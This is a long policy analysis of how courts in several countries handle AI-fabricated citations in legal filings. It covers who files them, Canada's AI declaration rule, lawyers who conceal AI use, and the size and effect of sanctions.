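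In the US, the split between lawyers and self-represented litigants has hardly changed in a year. In October 2025, Charlotin's list had 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers, so lawyers accounted for 42% of the combined total. They accounted for 39% of the roughly 1,200 cases added over the next twelve months. Ethics opinions, compulsory training and professional discipline apply only to lawyers, so if they had worked well, the lawyers' share should have fallen further. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than self-represented litigants over the same period, which would hide some of the benefit of these measures.

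### People without lawyers

Professional regulators can restrict a lawyer's right to practise, but they have no such power over members of the public. After the *Dayal* case, in which a solicitor gave a court a list of fictitious authorities, the Victorian regulator barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and required him to work under supervision for two years. It could not impose these restrictions on a tenant who filed the same list, because the tenant has no licence to practise. Court rules do apply to the tenant, who can follow them only if he or she knows about them.

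The rules haven't reached many of the people who file fabricated citations. In March 2025, a Queensland tribunal inferred that Ms LJY, who had cited several irrelevant or non-existent cases, did not know about the guidelines that the state's courts had written for non-lawyers ten months earlier. The defendant in *Bottrill*, who left out the verification that New South Wales requires, told the judge that she had very little time and that the proceedings deeply distressed her. Someone in that position is unlikely to look for a practice note.

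Canadian courts have made few allowances for litigants without lawyers. In *Okogun*, a 2026 immigration case, the Federal Court held a self-represented man to the same responsibility as a lawyer under its notice on AI. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal has a rule that forbids parties from citing non-existent cases or legislation. This permissive rule is very simple, yet a litigant named Blanes still relied on two cases that do not exist and a real one that does not support her point. Sookman (2026), a speech by a Canadian technology lawyer that collects these decisions, argues that the public largely understood Google but does not understand how language models fail.

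Knowing about the risk does not always prevent fabricated citations either. Ms Luck, the Australian litigant with several AI-assisted cases, told a Federal Court judge in 2024 that she had used AI and apologised in advance in case some of her citations were inaccurate, but she left the court to check them. At least one of the cases she cited did not exist.

She might have struggled to do it herself. Liu and colleagues point out that many American opinions are behind the paywalls of Westlaw and Lexis, and that some are missing even there. A person who can't find a case on a free website therefore can't tell whether it is fake or just missing from that site. Free copies also often lack the official page numbers, which makes it hard to confirm where a quotation appears. In Canada, a judge can reasonably expect anybody to look up a case, because CanLII, a free non-profit database, covers every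 Canadian jurisdiction. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that the non-profit Free Law Project offers in the United States for checking AI's work against court records.

This gap is the best argument for applying a ban to self-represented litigants. Someone who cannot check a citation cannot comply with a duty to check it, but can obey an instruction not to use a chatbot. However, a ban also takes away help with explaining the facts, organising documents and understanding procedure, none of which requires citing a case. A narrower instruction to cite only cases they have opened and read would be just as easy to obey and would leave that help in place, though it would still depend on litigants seeing it.

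Some courts and tribunals have tried to give people without lawyers guidance on AI. Queensland updated its guidelines for non-lawyers in September 2025, and Victoria's County Court has had guidelines for all litigants since July 2024. Australia's Fair Work Commission includes advice about AI in its guide to preparing for a hearing, where people with an upcoming hearing might read it. South Australia's Supreme Court was still considering guidance in late 2025, after surveying people about AI in its courts that May. American courts publish handbooks for people without lawyers, but Liu and colleagues found that these did not mention AI, fabricated citations or the possible penalties. Their example is New Jersey's guide, published in December 2024, eighteen months after *Mata*.

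No court appears to have published evidence on how many people read such guidance or whether it changes what they file. Individual failures are easy to find, but nobody counts the litigants who read the guidelines and removed bad citations. In *Page v Long*, almost a year after the County Court of Victoria's guidelines appeared, a self-represented defendant cited 13 cases to that court, 11 of which did not exist. Sixteen months after Queensland's first guidelines, a litigant in that state's Supreme Court cited non-existent cases and non-existent sections of legislation.

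A registry could cheaply test whether a warning reaches these filers by attaching a one-page notice, with a link to a free case database, to the forms it issues in alternate weeks. It could then compare the citations in documents returned by people who did and didn't receive the notice. The UNSW researchers recommend a similar measure, short plain-language sheets for self-represented litigants, along with a verification statement or checkbox on the relevant forms.

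### Lawyers in small firms

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, is the most detailed study of the lawyers behind these filings. It covers 114 American cases from Charlotin's list, with court orders dated from June 2023 to 7 October 2025, in which the court or the opponent had found inaccuracies that AI had caused or probably caused. Pfefferkorn read the orders to identify the lawyers responsible, checked the dockets when the orders did not name them, and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so the sample has 129 firms and government offices.

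| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–1,000 lawyers | 5 | 3.9% |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

Nine in ten of the firms in the fabricated-citation cases were solo or small practices. The two very large firms were K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56% of the cases and defendants in 31%. Five lawyers, all from solo or small practices, appeared in more than one case, and one family-court attorney appeared in four within 30 days.

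Pfefferkorn sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, but wrong guesses would not change the results much. A bigger problem is that the study does not estimate what share of all court filings come from small practices, so it cannot show that their lawyers are more careless. Small practices dominate the American legal profession and would produce most of the bad filings even if their lawyers were as careful as anyone else.

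The firm sizes are still useful for designing rules. A large firm can pay someone to track the AI orders of every judge its lawyers appear before, and can have a second person check each brief. A solo lawyer has to do both jobs alone, so disclosure orders that vary by judge burden that lawyer the most. Half of the practices in the sample had no colleague in the office to catch a mistake. A rule about supervision would do little for them, and Queensland's requirement to name a person responsible for the references would only identify the person who made the error.

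In firms with more than one lawyer, the error often begins with someone junior. In *Murray v State of Victoria*, for example, a land claim by the Wamba Wemba people in Australia's Federal Court, a junior solicitor working remotely could not access the firm's paper or electronic copies of the documents to be cited. The solicitor compiled the citations with Google Scholar and did not verify them, and most were false or incorrect. The supervising solicitor admitted that the oversight had been inadequate and that the firm had no system for checking the junior's work.

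Justice Bernard Murphy blamed the errors on inexperience and poor supervision, and found no bad faith. He did not refer anyone to the regulator, but he ordered the firm itself to pay the other side's costs of dealing with them, on the generous "indemnity" scale.

The Federal Court had no AI practice note at the time, and a restrictive one probably would not have helped. Most lawyers think of Google Scholar as a search engine, so the junior might have honestly said that no AI was involved, and the supervisor would have had no reason to doubt it. A duty to verify every citation would have applied, but the firm already had professional duties of that kind. It had not assigned anyone to open each reference before the document went out.

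*Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah appeal, shows the same weakness. According to Charlotin's list, an unlicensed law clerk got a non-existent case called *Royer v. Nelson* from ChatGPT, and neither lawyer reviewed the petition before filing it. Both lawyers said they had not known that anyone had used AI, so they could have honestly declared that no one had. Sookman describes busy Canadian lawyers who rely on juniors or outside freelancers without checking their work, and calls this a common theme in the reported cases.

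Time pressure and misplaced trust account for many of the rest. The solicitor in *Valu* cited poor health and lack of time. The lawyer in *JNE24*, who had used one chatbot to check another, admitted "an overconfidence in relying on AI Tools" and said he had assumed their output was inherently reliable. Legg, McNamara and Alimardani (2025), in *The Promise and the Peril of the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, attribute failures like these partly to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's answer over one's own doubts. They also point to "verification drift", in which people who mean to check the answers do so less and less as the answers keep looking right.

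Lawyers may be especially likely to trust a product sold to their profession. In *Farris*, the lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product made for lawyers. A rule that banned public chatbots but exempted legal software would miss perhaps three in ten of the cases with a named tool. That figure is rough because most entries don't name the tool, and lawyers may be more willing to name an expensive product than a free one.

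### Prosecutors and judges

When Pfefferkorn downloaded the list in October 2025, it contained no American cases involving prosecutors. Judges have since found problems in government lawyers' citations. In July 2026, Hala Jarbou, a federal judge in Michigan, wrote that the government had probably cited an AI-generated case in an immigration matter. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that she imposed no sanction but told the government to keep non-existent cases out of its future filings. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* mentions that a judge in Louisiana sanctioned lawyers for the city of New Orleans over invented citations in a civil rights case against an opponent who had no lawyer.

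In England, the Crown Prosecution Service has twice put non-existent cases before the High Court. The first time, its lawyers cited two fake cases in written submissions, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). The second time, a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, referred three times to a non-existent 2024 case, *R v J*, in her written reasons for continuing to prosecute a child. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that she said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. The judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but held that it made no difference to the outcome.

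Dhillon wrote her reasons to record a decision, and they came before the High Court only because the child's lawyers challenged it. A rule about court filings, restrictive or permissive, would not have applied when she wrote them. The service already required a person to check anything AI produced, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес that relays a *Guardian* report. The article says the false reference apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search.

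Rule 11 and the standing orders apply to people who present documents to a court, so they don't cover judges. In 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors introduced by AI, but they confirmed the cause only after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee asked. The Washington Times (2025) notes that both judges had signed the rulings. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT. A law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used generative AI, and the court issued the draft before anyone had checked it.

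Neals's chambers already prohibited generative AI in researching or drafting opinions, and so did the intern's law school, according to his letter reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A ban ought to be most likely to work in a small office under one person's direct control, such as a judge's chambers, though one breach doesn't show how many other interns obeyed. Wingate's response was closer to a permissive rule. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, he now requires a second clerk to review every draft and a print-out of every case it cites, which would make it harder for a fabricated case to get through even if an intern used ChatGPT secretly.

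Some courts have separate rules for judges. New South Wales is stricter with judges than with lawyers, since its guidelines forbid judges to use generative AI to write their reasons, analyse evidence or proofread a draft judgment. Queensland lets its judges use AI within their existing duties. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 answered. Torre News' *US federal judges increasingly turn to AI* (2026) reports that 60% of those who answered used at least one AI tool in their work, though judges interested in AI may have been the most likely to answer.

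A false citation in a judgment can do more damage than one in a brief, because the opposing side wants to find mistakes in a brief, while later lawyers may rely on a judgment without suspecting an error. In Quebec, a court overturned an arbitrator's decision because it rested on AI-fabricated reasons.

### What a rule for lawyers could achieve

If a new rule halved the number of Australian fabricated-citation cases involving lawyers and changed nobody else's behaviour, the 10 such cases in the UNSW data would become 5, and the total would fall from 87 to 82, or by 5.7%. A rule that prevented all the lawyers' cases would cut the total by only 11.5%. A leaflet that prevented one in fourteen of the cases involving self-represented litigants would reduce the total by as much as halving the lawyers' cases.

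The true effect could be larger if the record omits a larger share of lawyers' cases than of other cases. If it included only half of the lawyers' cases but all of the others, the true total would be 97 cases, 20 of them involving lawyers. Halving those 20 would reduce the total by about 10%. Counting cases also treats them as equally harmful, although a judge is more likely to accept a lawyer's citation without checking it.

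The same rule would prevent a larger share of cases in the United States, where lawyers account for more of the recorded cases. Halving the lawyers' 587 cases would cut the American total by about 20%, more than three times the percentage cut in Australia. American evidence that a professional rule works would therefore be a poor guide to how much it could achieve in Australia.

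## Whether lawyers obey AI rules or conceal their use

The best evidence on how often lawyers ignore AI rules they know about comes from the Federal Court of Canada, a national trial court that mostly reviews immigration decisions. Since December 2023, it has required everyone, with or without a lawyer, to declare AI-generated content in the documents they file. About five people made that declaration in the first year and a half.

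### Canada's declaration rule

Paul Crampton, then chief justice of the Federal Court, issued the first notice on 20 December 2023 and revised it on 7 May 2024. Under the revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the first paragraph of a document should include one sentence stating whether AI helped with the whole document or only with certain paragraphs. Naming the paragraphs was a new requirement, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024). The revised notice also states that a declaration will not in itself lead the court to draw an adverse inference, which means thinking worse of the document or its author.

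Filers must declare AI use when AI's role "resembles that of a co-author". They need not declare it if AI only criticised or suggested changes to text a person had already written, and the person decided what to change.

The court received two declarations in the rule's first ten months, one in English and one in French. Schmitz (2024), in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*, describes the two videos the court then posted, one in each language. Justice Alan Diner told viewers that they had to declare their use of AI if it was doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior lawyer or student. The English video had a little over 400 views after three days.

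In *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine *National*, Crampton said that "only three or four" of almost 28,000 filings in 2024 had declared AI use. By May 2025 the count was four or five, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). So the videos prompted at most two or three people to declare AI use in half a year.

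On 20 June 2025 the court amended its general guidelines to warn that anyone who failed to declare AI use might have to pay costs or explain why they were not in contempt, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*. Four days later, in *Hussein v Canada*, the Federal Court (2025) ordered an immigration lawyer to pay $100 personally. He had relied on Visto.ai for his references without checking them, and several of the cases did not exist. Associate Judge Catharine Moore had to issue four directions before he admitted using AI. She wrote that the real issue was "the failure to declare that use", not the use itself.

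In July, Justice Simon Fothergill ruled on submissions by Munchang Choi, a self-represented man in a dispute with his former employer. Choi admitted using AI to prepare the submissions, which cited a non-existent case. An earlier decision had made him aware that he had to declare AI use, but the Federal Court noted that he still had not filed a declaration. Schofield (2025), in *Federal Court judge strikes SRL’s submission in employment dispute*, reports that Fothergill removed Choi's motion record from the file and ordered him to pay $500.

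In an interview shortly before he retired at the end of October, Crampton warned lawyers who "thumb their noses" at the rule to expect larger costs orders and possibly contempt proceedings (Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*). In March 2026 the court ordered a national Indigenous fisheries organisation and its in-house lawyer to pay costs on a higher scale than usual after they relied on invented case law (Singh (2026), in *Federal Court imposes solicitor-client costs over AI-hallucinated case law filing*).

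Nobody seems to have published a count of declarations since these penalties began, so we can't tell whether they worked. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, asked 51 Canadian courts about AI that spring, but the Federal Court was among the 30 that did not answer. Diner, the judge in the English video, became chief justice on 6 July 2026, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *600% increase in cases has Federal court staff working weekends, skipping vacations*. He would be well placed to publish an updated count.

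In all three cases, the court discovered the AI use along with citations to cases that did not exist. Someone who uses AI without disclosing it but checks every citation has faced little risk from the rule so far.

### How many declarations were due

Suppose that 10% of the 28,000 filings in 2024 contained AI-generated text. About 2,800 declarations were then due. If four people made one, that is roughly one in 700. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody has measured AI use in the court's documents, but compliance looks poor under any plausible figure:

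| Share of filings with AI-generated text | Declarations due | Share made, if four people declared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 28 | 1 in 7 |
| 1% | 280 | 1 in 70 |
| 10% | 2,800 | 1 in 700 |
| 30% | 8,400 | 1 in 2,100 |

For four declarations to mean full compliance, only one filing in 7,000 could have contained AI-generated text.

Crampton probably used "filings" to mean new cases rather than documents. Law360 Canada's *CBA urges new funding* gives 24,780 new immigration proceedings for 2024, and the court expected about 3,000 cases of other kinds in 2025. If it received a similar number of those in 2024, the total would be about 27,780, which fits "almost 28,000". Documents are far more numerous. The Canadian Bar Association's *Meeting of Federal Court with CBA* records 15,385 submissions through the e-filing system in October 2024 alone.

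Many of those submissions were presumably routine, such as proof that one side had served a document on the other. But a case that reaches a judge usually contains written argument from both sides, and each document with AI-generated text needs its own declaration. If every case had two such arguments and 10% of them contained AI-generated text, 5,600 declarations were due and about one in 1,400 was made. Cases that end before anyone files an argument reduce the number due.

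It is harder to say whether 10% is realistic. Crampton inferred widespread use from conferences, where more than half the room raises a hand when somebody asks who is using AI. Nalini Reddy, who represents immigration lawyers on the committee that meets with the court, had already questioned that inference in November 2024. She was confident that most of the lawyers who said at a recent conference that they used AI meant work outside litigation, such as letters supporting visa applications. Such a letter may later reach the court as part of the official record of the visa decision, but the notice exempts those records.

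Reddy's point is sound, and a show of hands is a poor survey. Better numbers come from Australia, where Victoria's legal regulator included AI in its 2025 census of lawyers. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals* reports that 36.7% of those surveyed used AI in their practice, about 60% of them at least weekly. These users turned to public tools such as Claude more often than to products made for lawyers. Of the users, 39.6% relied on AI for legal research and case analysis, or about 14.5% of all the lawyers surveyed.

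That figure can't be applied directly to Canadian court documents, because some of those lawyers never go to court and one who used AI for research once counts the same as one who uses it in every case. It also leaves out people without lawyers, who may use AI more. Ten percent for Canada in 2024 is therefore a guess, though not an unreasonably high one.

### Why people did not declare

Crampton told National that people were either not using AI, unaware of the notice, or intentionally disregarding it. Low AI use alone cannot explain the numbers. People may also have been unsure what the notice covered, or afraid of the consequences of declaring their AI use.

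Some people may not have followed the court's notice because they did not know about it. The lawyer in *Hussein* did not mention it even in the letter he wrote to avoid paying costs, and someone who knew about it would probably have tried to explain why he had not complied. Many immigration applicants have no lawyer and deal with the court once in their lives, so they have little reason to look for notices to the profession. Ignorance should have become less common after the videos, the press coverage and the warnings to lawyers' representatives, but the count hardly changed.

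The court could easily test how much ignorance of the rule matters by adding a compulsory question about AI to its e-filing system for a random half of filers. This would show how many people declare AI use when they cannot miss the question. At the May 2025 meeting, a committee member suggested adding a similar checkbox to the system so that parties could ask for case management.

Lawyers may be unsure which uses of AI they must declare. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for the leading cases on a point, reads them all and writes the argument herself. Under the notice, no declaration is necessary if AI only made recommendations about content a human had already created, and she might reasonably think a list of cases is only a recommendation. In his video, Diner says she must declare this use, even if she has confirmed that every case is real. He also says the rule does not cover legal research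 software. If she gets the same list from an AI feature in her usual legal database, one of his examples requires a declaration and the other does not.

In November 2024 Crampton acknowledged that lawyers might also be unsure whether to declare AI translations, and that the court's guidance was less precise than he would like. Yet Diner's video, posted three weeks earlier, had said that AI translations needed a declaration. In May 2025, seventeen months after the first notice, a representative of intellectual property lawyers was still asking when the duty to declare AI use applied. The answer emphasized AI-drafted paragraphs about the evidence or the case law.

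Some people use AI without knowing it, so they can't declare it. The Victorian Law Reform Commission thinks actual use is probably higher than the census figure because products such as Google Search now have AI built in. But confusion about borderline cases does not explain why so few people declared the obvious ones. For example, pasting three paragraphs from ChatGPT into a brief is using AI as a co-author on any reading of the notice.

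The Federal Court promised to draw no adverse inference from a declaration of AI use. If lawyers kept quiet mainly because they feared the judge's disapproval, this should have helped, but only two people had declared anything six months later. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) recommends that disclosure rules include such a promise, because otherwise some litigants may stay silent. The Federal Court's experience suggests that the promise is not enough, though a rule without one might lead to even fewer declarations.

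The promise also covers only the judge. Crampton said he wanted declarations so that the other side would check citations "with much greater care". A lawyer who declares therefore invites closer scrutiny from her opponent and gets nothing in return. She can only lose time and perhaps some credibility if her citations are correct, and any false citation is more likely to be found. Until June 2025 the court had not punished anyone for staying silent, so a lawyer had no self-interested reason to declare.

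Lawyers who charge by the hour might also worry that clients will refuse to pay for work a machine did, but this does not fit the best-known Canadian cases. The lawyer in *Hussein* had not charged his client for the work. Moore compared *Hussein* with *Ko v Li*, an Ontario case about invented authorities in which the lawyer was not paid for the litigation either.

Choi is the clearest example of deliberate disregard, since he knew about the rule and did not comply, but he admitted using AI. The lawyer in *Hussein* did hide his AI use, at least until the fourth direction, but he may never have heard of the rule he was breaking. Neither case shows a lawyer reading the notice and then deciding to hide AI use from the court. Such lawyers probably exist, but there is no record of those who avoid detection.

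The individual cases cannot show how common each reason is, but the overall count of declarations is slightly more informative. The court tried reassurance in May 2024, explanation that November and warnings from June 2025, yet declarations were still rare when Crampton retired. That pattern fits better with people who never saw these efforts, or saw them and had no reason to respond, than with people who were only waiting for reassurance or a clearer definition.

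### JNE24 and concealment without an AI rule

Opponents of restrictive rules often argue that the rules cause lawyers to hide their AI use. The Institute for Justice, for example, predicted in 2024 that a compulsory certificate would lead some lawyers to deny using AI.

In one sense, rules that forbid AI use or require lawyers to declare it increase concealment by definition, because concealed use here means use that breaks such a rule and is not revealed. Illinois state courts do not require lawyers to declare AI use, so a lawyer there who uses ChatGPT without saying so is not concealing it. If Illinois adopted Canada's notice and she did nothing differently, her use would count as concealed. Thousands of undeclared Canadian filings therefore do not show that the notice made anyone more secretive.

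Restrictions might lead lawyers to lie about using AI, or to hide it from colleagues and supervisors who would otherwise have caught their mistakes. *JNE24 v Minister for Immigration and Citizenship*, an August 2025 case in Australia's Federal Circuit and Family Court, is a useful test of this claim. A lawyer who had used one chatbot to check another filed documents that cited non-existent cases, along with real ones that did not support his argument. When challenged, he emailed the court an amended version without the other side's consent. The Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession reports that he at first claimed to have done conventional legal research, and admitted using AI only later, in an affidavit.

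Probably no AI-specific rule applied to the lawyer. The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Practice and procedure update* (2026) announced a new practice direction on AI on 29 May 2026, more than nine months after the judgment. The court may have given less formal guidance before then, but the judge, Gerrard, measured the lawyer's conduct against ordinary professional duties. He wrote that the "vice" lay in putting false authorities before the court, and did not treat the use of AI as the offence.

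Gerrard was also unhappy with the apology, in which the lawyer said he now understood that he should have verified his citations. The judge found this "somewhat simplistic" because a lawyer must not only confirm that a case exists but also read it, make sure that no higher court has overturned it, and work out how it applies to the client's facts.

A restriction on AI use cannot have caused the lawyer to lie if none applied to him. He seems to have lied because he had been caught with false citations and feared the consequences. The same seems true of two other cases. Mata's lawyers kept quiet about ChatGPT for ten weeks in 2023, before their court had any AI rule. Heather Hersh gave the Fifth Circuit an account of her research that it did not believe, after it had decided not to require an AI certificate. A permissive rule that punishes false citations gives lawyers the same motive to lie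 once someone finds one.

In July 2026, Ontario's Law Society Tribunal suspended a lawyer after finding that she had lied about using ChatGPT (Mach, 2026, *Law Society Tribunal temporarily suspends lawyer's license after finding she lied*). The suspension may be the first in Canada to rest partly on AI use. Ontario's civil courts do not require lawyers to disclose AI use, but every factum, or written argument, must include a certificate stating that the signer is satisfied that each authority is authentic. If her case arose in those courts, she too hid AI use that she had no duty to disclose.

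Lawyers sometimes break this tool-neutral rule too. In January 2026 an Ontario judge asked a lawyer why his reply factum, which attributed quotations to cases that did not contain them, lacked the certificate. The judge could see that the certificate was missing, but a judge cannot tell whether a declaration is missing if only AI users must file one. British Columbia's Provincial Court avoids this problem by requiring filers to disclose their AI use when a judge asks, so they must tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie.

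These cases show that lawyers can conceal AI use even without a restriction, so concealment in a court that has one is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. Restrictions may still cause some concealment. The cases include only lawyers whose false citations were noticed, so they leave out anyone who hid AI use but filed accurate work.

### A comparison that could settle it

To find out whether bans make lawyers more likely to hide AI use, researchers would need to measure that use without relying on disclosures to courts. AI-text detectors are too unreliable to justify accusing an individual lawyer, but they can estimate the share of AI-written text across thousands of briefs if researchers first test their error rates on documents of known origin. Researchers could then compare that share with the share of briefs that declare AI use, before and after a new rule, in courts that adopted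 the rule and courts that did not.

Lawyers could also answer an anonymous survey designed so that no individual answer gives them away. Half would see a list of four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and report only how many are true. The other half would see the same list plus "I have used AI in a court document and hidden it from someone who would have wanted to know." If the first group averages 1.8 true statements and the second 2.0, about 20% of lawyers have hidden their AI use. The added statement has to describe the same behaviour in courts with and without a disclosure rule. If it were about breaking a rule, the estimate would always be zero in courts without one.

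Canada would suit a study of disclosure rules because the same lawyer may appear before bodies that require disclosure and bodies that have no AI policy. Macintosh Zheng found that 19 of 249 courts and tribunals required disclosure in July 2026, while 167 had no AI policy. Canada would not suit a study of full bans. Six Canadian bodies prohibit some uses of AI, mostly in evidence, but none prohibits using it for legal research. A study of bans would need to cover the few American judges who forbid AI drafting.

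Researchers would also have to decide whether to measure hiding as a share of AI use or as a number of briefs, because a ban can raise the share while lowering the number. Suppose lawyers in a permissive court use AI in 30 of every 100 briefs and hide it from their colleagues in 20 of those. A ban cuts AI use to 10 briefs, all of them secret. Critics can say that the ban drove AI underground, since the hidden share of AI use has risen from two-thirds to 100%, even though the number of briefs with hidden AI use has halved.

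A ban that most lawyers ignore could lead to more fabricated citations than no ban if secret AI use is much riskier than open use. Suppose 10% of briefs with secret AI use contain a fabricated citation, because no colleague checks the work, compared with 2% of briefs with open use. Without a ban, 20 secret and 10 open AI briefs in every 100 would produce 2.2 briefs with fabricated citations. If a ban cut AI use to 10 briefs, all secret, that number would fall to 1, but if it cut AI use only to 25, all secret, the number would rise to 2.5. Under these assumptions, the ban helps only if it brings AI use below 22 briefs in 100.

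## Whether detection, sanctions and citation checks work better than rules about tools

Some lawyers think the wording of a court's AI policy, whether restrictive or permissive, matters much less than whether somebody notices an invented case and how the judge responds, because anyone who files one has already broken a rule whatever the policy says. When Florida adopted its accuracy rule, with penalties up to dismissal, a commentary on the legal news site Above the Law, *Florida Makes New AI Rule* (2026), said that neither of the two amendments "should change anything".

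If that is right, the number of fabricated citations depends mostly on the chance of getting caught and the penalty that follows. Judges set the penalty and have raised it sharply in a few cases, but nobody knows the chance of getting caught.

### What happens after a court finds one

Most recorded cases end without a fine. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, an article for the Maryland State Bar Association, Langham (2026) counted the outcomes of the American cases on Charlotin's list up to 27 July 2026.

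| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded American cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a monetary sanction | 97 (18.5%) | 58 (8.7%) |
| Sanctions under $100 | 10 | 2 |
| Sanctions of $1,000 to $5,000 | 37 | 26 |
| Sanctions over $50,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Disciplinary referrals | 59 (11.3%) | 21 (3.1%) |

The share of cases with a monetary sanction fell by half, although Langham concludes that judges have lost patience with unverified citations. Self-represented litigants, whom judges tend to treat more gently, made up about 60% of the cases in both years, so they don't explain the fall. Delay probably explains part of it, because a judge who finds a false citation usually asks for an explanation first and decides on a penalty weeks or months later.

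Fifty consecutive entries on Charlotin's worldwide list, from two weeks in January 2026, give a better idea of the usual outcome. The court gave a warning in 21 of them and ordered someone to pay in only five. Nine entries list no consequence, and in four the court was still waiting for an explanation. Judges warned 16 of the 28 self-represented litigants but only five of the 21 lawyers.

The penalties in those two weeks varied widely. A self-represented litigant in California had to pay $500. A Florida court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 in costs and to talk to bar associations or law students about the experience. Two judges referred lawyers to the bar, and a lawyer in Arizona lost permission to appear in the case. In *Gharavi v. Google*, the judge imposed no penalty because the false citation came from Bloomberg Law, a commercial database, and the lawyer had not been reckless.

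Other courts have imposed harsher penalties. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings (Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*). Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports an Ontario costs order that an expert called the highest of its kind from any Canadian court or tribunal. Ontario's Law Society Tribunal has also suspended a lawyer for lying about ChatGPT.

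### HoosierVac and small fines

The best-known judicial statement that small fines do not work comes from *Mid Central Operating Engineers Health and Welfare Fund v. HoosierVac LLC*, in the federal court for the Southern District of Indiana. In October 2024 Rafael Ramirez, HoosierVac's lawyer, filed a brief citing a case that the magistrate judge, Mark Dinsmore, could not find. Ramirez withdrew the citation and apologised for "the confusion", without mentioning AI. Dinsmore then checked some of Ramirez's other briefs and found that two more each cited a non-existent case.

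At a hearing in January 2025, Ramirez admitted using AI to draft the briefs. He had used it before to draft agreements, and said he did not know it could invent cases. Dinsmore recommended a penalty of $15,000, or $5,000 per brief. He listed three earlier American cases with penalties of $2,000 to $5,000, including *Mata*, and wrote that these had "evidently failed to act as a deterrent". He took Ramirez's ignorance as evidence of this.

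Other judges and researchers, including Liu and colleagues, have repeated this finding, but it is a weak basis for a general conclusion. If Ramirez had never heard that AI invents cases, he had presumably not heard about the fines either, so a $50,000 fine in *Mata* would have deterred him no more than a $5,000 one. Judges' opinions on fabricated citations also cover only the lawyers whom earlier fines did not deter, and leave out any who read about *Mata* and then checked every citation.

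The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana reduced the penalty from $15,000 to $6,000 in May 2025. The district judge agreed that earlier penalties had not been a deterrent, but considered the training Ramirez had since taken, the damage to his reputation, and his referral to the state's disciplinary commission. Dinsmore had arrived at the higher figure from the same record and with the same aim. Neither judge had data on how lawyers respond to fines of different sizes.

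Ramirez told Dinsmore that he was still using AI, but only products he had been assured would not invent cases. Vendors have made that promise before and withdrawn it. A lawyer who responds to a penalty by changing products, without looking up the citations, could easily face a judge over fabricated citations again.

### Lawyers who do it again

The most extreme American example is Steven Feldman, who represented Affable Avenue, one of many sellers that a toy company had sued in New York over its trademarks. In June 2025 he asked the court to dismiss the claim. Two days later Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of errors. At least 13 of the cases in Feldman's brief did not exist, and eight real cases did not contain the words he quoted.

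According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Feldman then asked MacMull to check his new draft and falsely told him that he had already informed the court. When the judge ordered Feldman to explain himself, he attributed a sentence to the *Mata* decision that came from a law firm's article about it. In August, shortly before the hearing, he filed a proposed brief citing two more decisions that did not exist.

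On 5 February 2026 Failla struck out the defence and entered judgment against Feldman's client. She wrote that Feldman "was not dissuaded by Court orders or the threat of sanctions", though she did not object to lawyers using AI. The judgment penalised a company that had not written the briefs, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the company would now have to sue its lawyer for malpractice. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, the judge later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

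Other lawyers besides Feldman have kept filing fabricated citations after an opponent caught them. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a foreclosure appeal in which the opening brief cited six non-existent cases. After the other side pointed this out, the lawyer filed more, including some in the reply brief that admitted "a serious error", bringing the total in the appeal papers to 23. In another New York case from October 2025, recorded by Ropes & Gray, defence lawyers answered a motion for sanctions over fabricated citations with a brief that contained more of them. They said they had thought the motion was minor and had not reviewed their response.

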